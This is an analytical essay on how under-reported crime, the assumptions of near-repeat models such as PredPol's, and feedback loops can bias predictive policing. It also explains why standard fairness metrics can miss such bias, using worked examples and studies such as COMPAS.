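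Half of that comparison uses simulated records. Zilka and colleagues applied national arrest rates to a single county and had to guess how strongly past arrests predict unseen crimes. The gap between Black and white people persisted when they varied these guesses, but the results for Hispanic people were unstable. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the study is a good reason not to treat a comparison based on arrests alone as proof that a score is fair.

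The two studies are compatible because they concern largely different offences. Arrests may understate one group's share of robberies and overstate its share of drug offences. Chicago's list counted arrests for both violence and narcotics, so its scores could have contained errors in opposite directions. No single correction for "biased arrests" would have fixed both.

### Finding the gaps

Police records alone cannot show what share of crimes was recorded. Sixty recorded burglaries could be 60 per cent of 100 burglaries or 30 per cent of 200. Researchers have recently tried several ways around this problem.

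In *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026) look for areas with unusual crime records. They divided Mexico City into 1,058 small areas and used more than 1.8 million crime records to build a profile of each, including the hours and days of the week when its crimes occurred. They then used a model to match each area with others that had similar patterns, and measured how far its profile differed from theirs. A large difference might come from underreporting, but it could also come from a stadium or a change in police practice. The researchers say that records alone can't distinguish these causes, and they offer the method as a way to decide where to investigate first. The method could also miss a reporting gap that affects many similar areas alike, since none of them would stand out.

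Another approach accounts for missing crimes within the model. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) shows how to fit a self-exciting model when the share of crime reported varies by area. This is more careful than dividing the finished forecast by a reporting rate, because it allows for missing crimes while estimating how one crime triggers another. But it requires good information about reporting rates, which, according to the paper, are often hard to determine and may change over time.

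Wu and Frias-Martinez infer reporting rates from census figures such as poverty, unemployment and the share of residents who speak no English. In tests on Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis, their forecasts were fairer but less accurate. The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because the forecasts were checked against police records, so a model that correctly predicted unrecorded crimes would seem to be wrong. The choice of census figures is a bigger risk. A model built on the assumption that poor areas report less crime would have adjusted the figures for parts of Bogotá in the wrong direction, because Usaquén was rich and had the lowest reporting rate.

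*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates policing in Baltimore using the same reporting probability for every neighbourhood, which it lists as a limitation. A constant rate cancels out in comparisons between areas, so the simulation can't show the effect of uneven reporting.

A victim survey could supply the missing rates if it were large enough. The American survey normally reaches about 240,000 people a year, which is enough to estimate rates for the country but not for a city's neighbourhoods. In 2024 the government gave half the sample a new questionnaire, so the main results came from only about 109,000 people. The estimated share of robberies reported to police rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 73 per cent in 2024, while the share for rape and sexual assault fell from 46 to 24 per cent. Such large changes in one year are probably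 due partly to the small number of victims interviewed. Below the national level, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal victimization statistics for the 22 largest U.S. states now available* (2025) announces figures for whole states, each based on three years of interviews.

Burglary reporting rates are hard to measure at the scale of a patrol map. By a rough calculation, a surveyor needs around 100 burglaries to estimate a neighbourhood's reporting rate to within about ten percentage points. At the national rate of 8.2 burglaries per 1,000 households a year, the surveyor would have to survey about 12,000 households to find that many, which is more than many neighbourhoods contain. A PredPol square was 150 metres on a side and would rarely hold more than a few hundred households.

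Even Bogotá's survey was small for estimating reporting rates by district. If its 10,000 interviews were spread evenly, each district had about 530, and Usaquén's 13 per cent came from roughly a dozen people who had reported a crime. If so, much of the difference between districts could be chance. The simulation still works as a demonstration because it shows what would follow if the rates were right, but a police force that used those rates to move patrols would be responding partly to sampling error.

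Surveys also usually record where people live, while forecasts predict where crimes happen. If someone who lives in a suburb has a phone stolen in the city centre, the theft counts towards the suburb's reporting rate, and a correction based on that rate would adjust the crime figures for the wrong area.

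## Whether the models' assumptions add to the disparity

Uneven records will distort any crime map, but a forecasting model can add to the distortion if its designers were wrong about how crime spreads or what effect patrols have. Researchers have tested PredPol's model more than any other because the company's founders published its equation.

### Near-repeat theory and the self-exciting model

Near-repeat theory holds that one crime soon leads to others nearby because of how offenders behave. Burglars go back to streets whose weak points they know, and a gang shooting can set off reprisals. In *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011), Mohler, Short and colleagues applied a method from the study of earthquake aftershocks to 5,376 reported burglaries in the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles. They classed about 13 per cent of the burglaries as aftershocks of earlier ones, and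 about 63 per cent of these hit the same house again. The extra risk was highest in the first day or two and reached 50 to 100 metres from the original break-in.

By the designers' estimate, then, about 87 per cent of burglaries belonged to the long-run background rate and were not aftershocks. The tenth of the area that their model rated riskiest each day contained 660 of 2,627 burglaries, compared with 547 for a map based only on recent crimes. The designers attributed the improvement to the background rate.

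The version that Los Angeles police tried in the field looks only at crimes inside the same square. Its equation is the one from the Indianapolis study, except that the background rate comes from past crimes alone:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Suppose a square has a background rate (μ) of 0.02 burglaries a day, or about seven a year. Each burglary triggers 0.2 more on average (θ), and the extra risk shrinks by almost a tenth each day (ω = 0.1). Just after a burglary, the rate is 0.02 + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.04, twice the background rate. A week later it has fallen to about 0.03. If a second burglary happens then, the rate rises to about 0.05. But a square with a background rate of 0.06 would still rank higher, even if it had had no burglaries for months.

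The software has to estimate which crimes are aftershocks. It starts with guessed settings and uses them to calculate the probability that an earlier crime triggered each later one. It then re-estimates the settings from those probabilities and repeats the process until the estimates barely change. In the example, the second burglary would count as one-third aftershock and two-thirds background. An extra record can therefore raise a square's forecast for a few weeks through the aftershock term and for a year through the background rate.

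### What the equation assumes

The equation assumes that police records show every crime, which works much better for earthquakes. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes one critic's explanation that for earthquakes "you have seismographs everywhere". Police also send patrols towards recent burglaries, whereas seismologists don't move their instruments towards the latest tremor.

The equation also assumes that a past crime raises the risk of another, which criminologists call a "boost". The alternative is a "flag", a lasting feature that attracts crime. A house with a weak back door might attract three burglars acting independently, and the records would look much like a chain of near repeats. When the criminologist Shane Johnson simulated burglaries in 2008, the versions with a boost matched real data much better than those without.

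The size of the boost is harder to establish. In *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, Reinhart and Greenhouse (2017) simulated crimes whose causes they knew, then left one feature of the places out of the model. On average, the model overestimated θ by 0.18 and the duration of the boost by 70 per cent. They warn that earlier studies may have overstated aftershocks for the same reason. PredPol's model gives each square its own background rate, which should remove much of the error, but it would still miss changes during the year, such as a building falling empty.

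Mistaking a flag for a boost may do little harm to the forecast, since both kinds of place have more burglaries than average. It matters more for the response, because a boost calls for a patrol this week and a flag for a better lock. Mohler and colleagues made a similar point in 2011 about areas with lasting and temporary problems. The mistake would also make a map look fairer on Loi and colleagues' test, under which short runs of crime usually count as acceptable evidence but long-run rates shaped by segregation do not.

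Risk terrain modelling, which Snider prefers, has the opposite weakness, in that it can attribute crime to a place's features when the crime spread from nearby. Reinhart and Greenhouse simulated a risky zone where crimes triggered near repeats in a harmless ring around it. A model that left out near repeats estimated a raised risk in the ring too. An analyst using such a model could attribute burglaries to a bus stop when they had spread from the next street.

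PredPol's designers also assumed that police presence is the way to prevent crime. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, trace this idea to neo-classical criminology, in which offenders weigh risks against benefits and a visible officer raises the risk. In positivist theories, crime has causes such as poverty or mental disposition, which patrols do not change. Mohler and colleagues found some support for the designers' assumption in the Los Angeles trials, where patrols guided by the forecasts cut crime by an average of 7.4 per cent.

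But the same paper describes police intervention as "unaccounted for by the model". A patrol can deter a burglar, which would reduce later crime records and move forecasts elsewhere. It can also discover offences, which would add to the records and bring patrols back. The equation has no term for either effect. The main simulations of feedback include discovery but not deterrence, so they are more likely to produce a feedback loop than simulations that included both.

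### Oakland's drug records

Kristian Lum and William Isaac published the best-known of these simulations in *To predict and serve?* (2016), which the AI Incident Database reproduces. To compare police records with a measure of crime that did not come from the police, they built an artificial population that matched Oakland's and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each part of the city used illegal drugs.

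Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the population, but drug arrests were concentrated in two areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them, and their residents were mostly poor and non-white.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police department's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have sent targeted patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, and to people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. The survey suggested that these groups used drugs at similar rates.

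In a second experiment, Lum and Isaac added 20 per cent to the number of crimes observed in each targeted square and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The predicted rate in targeted squares exceeded the rate elsewhere by a growing margin. This shows how a feedback loop would work, but they chose the 20 per cent figure for illustration and did not measure it.

The first experiment is weak evidence against near-repeat theory. Lum told Science News, in *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, that there was nothing wrong with PredPol's algorithm. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where she worked, she writes that any reasonable model would have made very similar predictions from the same data. The twofold disparity came from the records. Only the second experiment concerns what forecasting might add to that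 disparity.

Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied that she and Isaac chose drug crime because a health survey offered an independent comparison, and that their argument applied to any unrepresentative police data. In *Human in the Loop*, Isaac (2018) adds that PredPol's lobbyist, in emails with San Francisco police, had listed drug crime among the company's predictions. The Markup later found four agencies that used the software to predict drug crime.

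The reply shows that forecasting drug crime was a realistic use, but not that a burglary forecast would have produced a similar disparity, since most burglary records begin with a call from a resident. Lum answers, correctly, that residents' reports can be unrepresentative too, but the Bogotá simulation suggests that the resulting errors need not fall on the same groups.

Another objection was that the study placed drug users at home, but people don't always use drugs there. HRDAG responds that about 65 per cent of the incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. This supports the estimate of where people use drugs, but police may still make many of their arrests on the street, which could explain some of the gap between the two maps.

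### Two areas and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically how such a loop behaves. They imagined one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls that stand for past crime records:

1. Each morning someone draws a ball and puts it back. A red ball sends the officer to area A, and a black ball sends the officer to area B.
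2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate. The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every possible split is equally likely.

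An urn that starts with many balls roughly keeps its initial split. The two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. If an urn started with those numbers, the first area's share would nearly always settle within about three percentage points of 62 per cent, even if both areas had the same amount of crime. An officer who chose between the areas by coin toss would eventually find that the rates were equal.

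Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to area A and 11 per cent of visits to area B. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run every patrol goes to B, although a fair division, in proportion to those rates, would send about 52 per cent there. Each crime found in an area makes later patrols there more likely, and patrols find crime slightly more often in B, so B's advantage compounds.

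Reaching the long-run result can take centuries, however. If each area starts with ten balls and chance is ignored, A's count must grow about a thousandfold before B gets even two-thirds of the patrols. With one officer finding a crime every nine or ten days, that would take roughly 800 years.

Patrols can concentrate in one area faster when the gap in crime is larger and when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues also simulated an urn in which each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every day. They used estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 daily drug offences for the two Oakland areas. The area with more offences should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days its share had moved close to 100 per cent.

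Reports from residents change the result a great deal, because they come in from both areas wherever the officer is. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, and the rates are again 10 and 11 per cent, B's long-run share of patrols, b, satisfies:

b = (0.11b + 0.11) ÷ (0.11b + 0.11 + 0.10(1 − b) + 0.10)

In the numerator, 0.11b is what the officer discovers in B and 0.11 is what its residents report. The denominator adds the same two amounts for A. The solution is 53.6 per cent, only about one percentage point above the correct share. With the two Oakland rates, the busier area would get about 60 per cent of patrols instead of 57.

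Ensign and colleagues emphasise that residents' crime reports reduce the error but don't remove it. For burglary, where officers discover only a small share of recorded offences, the remaining error in this model would be very small. But the calculation assumes that residents report the same share of crime in both areas. PredPol's algorithm performed worse than the urn model. When the researchers retrained it daily on the latest 180 days of data, its forecasts seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

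Their correction changes the data that goes into the model, not the algorithm. The more often police visit an area, the smaller the share of their discoveries there that the model receives. Suppose an officer spends 90 days in area A and 10 in area B, and the crime rate is the same in both, so that the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of days in each. The officer finds nine crimes in A and one in B. The correction gives each discovery a 10 per cent chance of being kept in A and a 90 per cent chance in B, so on average 0.9 of a crime remains from each area. It keeps all reports from residents.

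In simulations, the corrected forecasts fluctuated widely around the true ratio of crime. To use the method, a department would need to know where its patrols went and which incidents they discovered, but the records The Markup studied did not separate patrol discoveries from public reports. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction might fail if discovered and reported incidents don't follow the true crime rates.

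### Hot spots from random crime

Chapman, Ugwudike and colleagues argue that the choice of model can create a biased feedback loop even when the data contain no bias. In their simulation, they scattered crimes at random over 1,600 squares, so no square was truly more dangerous than another. Police recorded 30 per cent of crimes as a baseline and more in squares with higher forecasts, because the simulation assumed that more officers would find more crime. The feedback was visible by day 10, and by day 48 the squares had separated into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one.

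A square that had a few extra crimes by chance got a higher forecast. Police then recorded more of its later crimes, and the forecast stayed high because the model treated the difference in recording as a difference in crime.

Other runs in the same study narrow this conclusion. When the researchers removed police recording, the model correctly classified the random crimes as background. When patrols added only a little to a high baseline, the squares did not diverge. Data resembling recorded crime in Kent, with few incidents per square, produced less reinforcement, though the researchers call those results inconclusive. One random run had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten in every square, which is about 500 times the rate in the boxes PredPol marked in Southwest Los Angeles.

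In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, their 2026 paper on Baltimore, Samin Semsar and colleagues object to the claim. They say that if police go only to the ten top-ranked areas, hot spots could appear even when the model ranks every area the same, simply because there are too few officers to cover them all. They add that the test that took out police recording changed the data but not the model, so it cannot show that the model was at fault.

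The top-ten objection does not fit the method Chapman and colleagues describe, in which extra recording rises gradually with the forecast, with no cut-off. It applies better to PredPol in the field, where officers received a map of only the top twenty boxes. The point about changing the data is stronger. To find out how much the near-repeat model contributes to the disparity, researchers would have to run a different model through the same loop.

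### Forecasts and hot-spot maps in Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues did this for 300 simulated days, using Baltimore's real crime records from the start of 2019. They compared PredPol's model with two versions of an ordinary hot-spot map, which spreads each past crime over the surrounding area and adds up the results. One version used the past month of crimes and the other used at least a year. They ran all three in eight scenarios, covering every combination of 40 or 400 officers, with or without residents' reports, and all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

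Averaged over the 300 days, police detected the largest share of crimes under PredPol's model in seven of the eight scenarios. The model also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in average police share in five scenarios, and the smallest gap in police relative to crime in six. These results favour PredPol's forecast over a hot-spot map.

The advantage of PredPol's model shrank with time. Police became less evenly distributed between neighbourhoods under the model in all eight scenarios, and bias grew faster than under the hot-spot maps on most measures. The exception was the racial gap in police share, which grew fastest under the one-month map in five scenarios. By the last day, the long-term map was the most accurate method in six scenarios. The researchers did not run the simulation for longer because changes in the city's crime would have become hard to separate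 from the effects of feedback.

The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the model used. Black neighbourhoods received more police on average in most simulations. When PredPol's model used data on aggravated assaults, it moved patrols further towards these neighbourhoods. When it used data on all crimes, patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios, and places such as Mount Vernon and Canton ended up with a larger share of police than of crime. A critic who expects the model to harm Black residents would therefore need to check which crimes a department includes in the data.

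The study's assumptions about detection limit how well its results apply to real policing. Each officer had a 50 per cent chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood, so three officers would detect 87.5 per cent of crimes there. Real patrols discover a far smaller share of burglaries, so the high detection rate probably makes the feedback loop much stronger than it would be in practice.

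The researchers also treated the police records as a complete list of crimes, which they acknowledge is untrue. So when they found that a neighbourhood had police in proportion to its crime, that meant recorded crime. If Baltimore's officers had recorded a larger share of offences in Black neighbourhoods than elsewhere before 2019, a forecast that sent extra patrols there for that reason would have looked fair in this study. The researchers could compare how much disparity each method added, but they couldn't measure how much the records already contained.

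### The assumptions behind Chicago's list

Chicago's Strategic Subject List was based on similar assumptions about people. In late 2013, a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man on the South Side, and warned him not to commit any more crimes. According to Lum and Isaac, McDaniel had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police. He was one of about 400 people on the list, then called the "heat list", which the department drew up from arrest data and geographic location.

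The later scores used arrests as evidence of conduct and past shootings as a sign of danger. A past shooting could raise a person's risk by starting a feud (a "boost"), or it could reflect a risk that already existed because the person lives or works somewhere dangerous (a "flag"). A warning might help to stop a feud, but it would do little for someone whose risk came mainly from where they worked.

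Predicting whether someone will be a "party to violence", as either victim or offender, makes sense if the same people tend to be both. But a commander can't tell from the score whether a man is likely to shoot someone or to be shot, and those two risks call for different kinds of police visit.

Feedback would also work differently in Chicago's model than in PredPol's, which uses the same kind of record as both input and label. An extra drug arrest could raise a Chicago resident's score, but it would not count as a correct forecast, because the model was predicting shootings. If patrols added many drug arrests unrelated to shootings, re-estimating the model should reduce the weight of such arrests. That protection is only partial, since police usually identify the offender in a shooting by making an arrest. It also depends on updates, and Chicago's scores went more than two years without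 one.

The inputs that the inspector general listed for the fifth version did not include whether an officer had visited someone. If a warning persuaded a man to stay out of a feud and he was not shot, the data would show a high score followed by no shooting, just as they would if he had never been in danger.

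## Why a biased system can pass standard fairness tests

When police fail to record an offence, the offender looks innocent in the data. An auditor who checks a model against that data will count the model as correct for not flagging the offender. A model can therefore do well on many fairness metrics by copying the gaps in police records.

### A model with no recorded errors

Two hypothetical groups each have 1,000 people, including 100 offenders. Police record 60 of the offenders in group A, 30 of those in group B, and no innocent people. A model then reproduces these records exactly.

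| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Errors, judged by the records | 0 | 0 |
| Actual offenders | 100 | 100 |
| Offenders the model missed | 40 | 70 |

Measured against the records, the model has false positive and false negative rates of zero in both groups and precision of 100 per cent, so it satisfies equal opportunity, equalised odds and calibration. But it flags 60 per cent of group A's offenders and only 30 per cent of group B's. It flags no innocent people, so the unfairness is entirely between offenders. If police use the flags to choose people for prosecution, an offender in group A is twice as likely to be prosecuted as one in group B.

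Real models make mistakes, so no actual audit would look this clean, but milder forms of the problem are common. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) warn that a model trained on a biased label can appear to satisfy a fairness metric because the metric "has inherited the biases of the outcome". They reviewed 14 datasets that researchers use to test fairness methods in fields such as lending, hiring and criminal justice, and judged that 69 per cent had this kind of label problem.

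### Two explanations for the same records

At least two quite different situations would produce 60 records in group A and 30 in group B:

| | Offenders in A | Offenders in B | Recording rate in A | Recording rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal offending, unequal recording | 100 | 100 | 60% | 30% |
| Unequal offending, equal recording | 120 | 60 | 50% | 50% |

If police record offenders in both groups at the same rate, the model finds half the offenders in each group and satisfies equal opportunity, but if the groups offend at the same rate, it fails badly. The records, the flags and every metric calculated from them are identical in the two cases, so an auditor who has only the records can't tell which is true. More records of the same kind would not help, because groups ten times as large would produce 600 and 300 records, which would fit both explanations equally well. If police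 never record an innocent person, the records do set a minimum of 60 offenders in group A and 30 in group B.

Demographic parity does detect a difference between the groups, since the model flags 6 per cent of one and 3 per cent of the other. It compares flags without using the label, so label errors don't affect the calculation. But the gap is 2 to 1 whether the groups differ in offending or in recording, and a designer who removes it without knowing the cause may make things worse. Suppose the model flags only 30 recorded offenders in each group. If offending is equal, it now finds 30 per cent of the offenders in both groups. If recording is equal, it finds 25 per cent of group A's offenders and 50 per cent of group B's, a disparity that did not exist before.

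*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar result from simulated lending data with biased labels. Enforcing demographic parity removed all the disparities between groups, but according to the paper, this happened because the simulation distorted the labels in a simple way, and it would not hold in general. The other fairness constraints failed because they all relied on the biased labels.

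### Why the metrics conflict

Standard fairness metrics can conflict even when every label is correct, so complete records would not end the argument over fairness. Suppose police know about every offender, and 20 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B have offended. A model flags 60 per cent of the offenders in each group, and half the people it flags in each group are offenders. It therefore also flags 15 per cent of the non-offenders in group A, but only about 7 per cent of those in group B.

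| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 200 | 100 |
| Offenders flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Non-offenders flagged | 120 | 60 |
| All non-offenders | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% |

The model's detection rate and precision are the same for both groups, but non-offenders in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. If each flag led to twelve extra police visits a year, non-offenders would average 1.8 extra visits in group A and 0.8 in group B.

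Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the general relationship. With p for the base rate:

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − false negative rate)

The false positive rate is 0.25 × 1 × 0.6, or 15 per cent, for group A and 0.111 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7 per cent, for group B. If precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too.

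A designer can equalise the false positive rates only by making another measure worse. Lowering group A's rate to 6.7 per cent while keeping its precision at 50 per cent would mean finding 53 of its 200 offenders instead of 120. Raising group B's rate to 15 per cent would mean flagging another 75 innocent people and would reduce the group's precision to 31 per cent.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They asked for calibration within each group, the same average score for offenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-offenders in both groups. Call those two averages x and y. If the scores are calibrated, the average score across a whole group equals its base rate:

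p = px + (1 − p)y

Rearranging gives:

p ÷ (1 − p) = y ÷ (1 − x)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1 and y is 0 and the rearrangement would require dividing by zero. This is why the model that copied the police records could pass all the tests at once, even though the groups' recorded base rates were 6 and 3 per cent. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgment, so it is no reason to prefer an officer's estimate to a computer's.

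The conflict came to public attention through COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It found that the tool had wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate for white defendants. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that people labelled high risk were about equally likely to be rearrested whatever their race. Both claims were correct. In the data Chouldechova used, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were rearrested, so a tool with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate at the same precision would have meant missing about 70 per cent of the Black defendants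 who were rearrested.

Some researchers think the theorems matter less in practice. Bell (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, finds that if designers accept small differences between groups, many models nearly satisfy several metrics at once, even when base rates differ moderately. A more precise model makes this easier. At 80 per cent precision, the false positive rates in the example would be 3.8 and 1.7 per cent, a gap of about 2 percentage points instead of 8, but group A's rate would still be more than twice group B's. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the closer a score comes to meeting all three of their conditions, the closer the data must be to equal base rates or perfect prediction. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large a gap to tolerate.

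*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proposes another way to achieve both equal error rates and equal precision. It first equalises the error rates, then argues that changing the stakes of a classification can make precision equal too. This relies on people changing their behaviour in response to the stakes. It would be hard to defend in policing if it meant giving one racial group a heavier penalty for the same flag.

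### What group averages hide

Groups with the same average score can receive very different treatment. Suppose 900 people in group C score 10 and the other 100 score 90, while everyone in group D scores 18. Both groups average 18. If police act on scores above 50, they flag 100 people in group C and nobody in group D.

Calibration would not prevent this. If the scores are accurate percentages, each group has 180 offenders, so even the base rates are equal. Yet the threshold catches 90 of group C's offenders, along with 10 people who did nothing, and none of group D's offenders.

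An auditor also needs to know why everyone in group D has the same score. They may all have the same risk. Or they may have the same mixture of risks as group C, but the model gives everyone the district average because its only data on them is where they live. If police lower the threshold to 15, they still flag 100 people in group C but flag all 1,000 in group D, including 820 who have done nothing. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, compare scoring people by district to redlining. A bank could judge applicants by neighbourhood and ignore their incomes and credit histories. Even if its scores were calibrated for each race, the bank could still deny loans to creditworthy people in minority areas.

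Precision can also suggest bias where there is none. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical bank that lends to anyone with at least a 90 per cent chance of repaying. Each white applicant has either a 95 or a 50 per cent chance, and each Black applicant either a 99 or a 50 per cent chance, so the bank's white borrowers repay 95 per cent of the time and its Black borrowers 99 per cent. An auditor might conclude that the bank held Black applicants to a higher standard, although it applied the same rule to everyone. An auditor could make the same mistake when comparing how often police searches of different groups find a weapon.

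Corbett-Davies and Goel would replace parity tests with a rule that treats people of similar risk alike. A department would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected traits where they improve the estimate, and apply one threshold to everyone. In the Broward County data, women with a COMPAS score of seven were rearrested less than half the time, while men with the same score were rearrested more than 60 per cent of the time, so a score that ignored sex overstated women's risk.

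The threshold depends on how the benefit of preventing a crime compares with the harm of detaining someone. If the benefit is twice the harm, the rule is to detain people whose risk is at least 50 per cent. This is a better guide than an average because it applies to individual decisions. But it needs an accurate estimate of risk, and Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that there is "no easy solution" when the only labels are arrests and convictions. In the first example, a single threshold applied to recorded risk would flag the same 60 and 30 people.

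### Controlling for arrests and neighbourhood

Auditors often try to isolate the effect of race by comparing people who are alike in other ways. Angwin and colleagues controlled for criminal history, later offending, age and sex, and found that Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher risk score. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, but 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

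The smaller figure may understate the effect of race, because adjusting for criminal history can remove part of the effect that an auditor wants to measure. In the first example, the model flags everyone with a police record and nobody else. Among people with a record, it therefore flags 100 per cent of both groups, and among people without one, it flags nobody. An auditor who makes these comparisons will find no effect of group membership, although group A's offenders are still twice as likely as group B's to be flagged.

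Controlling for neighbourhood can hide discrimination in the same way. Jung and colleagues point out that a study of redlining that controlled for the borrower's neighbourhood would find no discrimination, because lenders used neighbourhood to discriminate. They also cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black workers and had little to do with the job. A study that compared only workers with the same education would have missed the harm.

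People with the same arrest record may have behaved differently. Suppose police record 60 per cent of offences in one neighbourhood and 30 per cent in another. Three recorded offences would suggest about five actual offences in the first and ten in the second. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses this reasoning to show that adding neighbourhood to a model can improve its predictions of arrest while making its predictions of crime worse. The model correctly predicts that the person in the more heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to be arrested again, but that person may be less likely to offend.

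In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object to the usual way of testing for discrimination. They discuss a famous study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where 44 per cent of male applicants got in but only 35 per cent of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments. It arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The usual test holds department constant and treats any remaining gap as discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this treats sex as a bodily trait separate from social patterns, such as who feels suited to mathematics, when those patterns are part of what sex means in society.

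They compare this to estimating the effect of being Catholic while holding constant a person's belief in the resurrection and attendance at Mass. Both are part of what makes someone Catholic, so it is unclear what effect would be left to measure. They think the same is true of race. If living in a segregated district and being stopped often are part of what it means to be Black in an American city, an auditor who holds both constant has removed part of race from a test of racial discrimination.

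This is a strong argument against treating an adjusted figure as the whole effect of race. It leaves open which features are part of race and which are only correlated with it, and people will disagree about many of them. Controlling for location also has good uses, such as finding out whether an officer treats Black and white pedestrians differently on the same street. That comparison can't show whether the department was right to send the officer there, so an auditor who cares about both questions needs both the adjusted and the unadjusted figures.

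Jung and colleagues offer a compromise: they use all the available information to estimate each person's risk, then compare how police treat people of different races with the same estimated risk. Neighbourhood can explain a difference in treatment only to the extent that it helps predict the outcome. They applied this method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops in New York between 2008 and 2011, measuring risk as the chance that a search would find a weapon. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people of similar risk, and the gaps were much larger than in a standard analysis that controlled for everything. The method suits weapon searches because a search usually settles whether the person had a weapon. If the outcome were a new arrest, the estimated risk would include the effects of unequal policing.

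### Testing assumptions about missing offenders

An auditor who doesn't know the recording rates can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how much they would have to differ to change a conclusion. In the first example, police have recorded twice as many offenders in group A as in group B. If police are k times as likely to record an offender in group A as one in group B, group A has 2 ÷ k times as many offenders as group B. At k = 1.5, group A still has a third more. At k = 2 the groups are equal, and above that group B has more. People can then argue about whether police could plausibly be at least twice as likely to record offenders in group A.

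Chouldechova warned in 2017 that fairness findings could mislead if police caught offenders from different groups at different rates. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova tested this with the COMPAS data in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020). For simplicity, they assumed that there were no false arrests and that police had missed some white reoffenders but no Black ones. They then asked what would follow if the missed reoffenders made up 12 per cent of all white defendants, enough to make the two groups' reoffending rates equal.

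With equal reoffending rates, the disparities in error rates grew for most ways of dividing the missed offenders between high-risk and low-risk defendants, even though the theorems attribute the conflict to unequal base rates. If most of the missed white offenders had low scores, COMPAS had wrongly rated even more white offenders as low-risk than the arrest data suggested. The recorded false positive rate for white defendants was 23 per cent. By the paper's formula, the true rate could be between about 4 and 29 per cent, still well below the rate for Black defendants. ProPublica's finding on false positives therefore holds after this correction.

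Northpointe's defence of COMPAS was less secure. COMPAS passed a test of calibration by race, but it would fail if police had missed as few as 20 white reoffenders, all with a score of eight. If police had missed no more than a tenth of the white reoffenders at any score, 30 would be enough to make it fail. The same method can also show that a tool's apparent bias may be due to missing data. A score built from Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overstate the risk from white offenders, but it would be calibrated if police had missed about 7 per cent of white reoffenders.

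The main weakness of sensitivity analysis is that the range of possible answers can be too wide to use. For example, researchers often measure accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, where 50 per cent is no better than a coin toss. COMPAS's figure for white defendants was about 69 per cent. With the missing offenders included, the true figure could be from 51 to 84 per cent.

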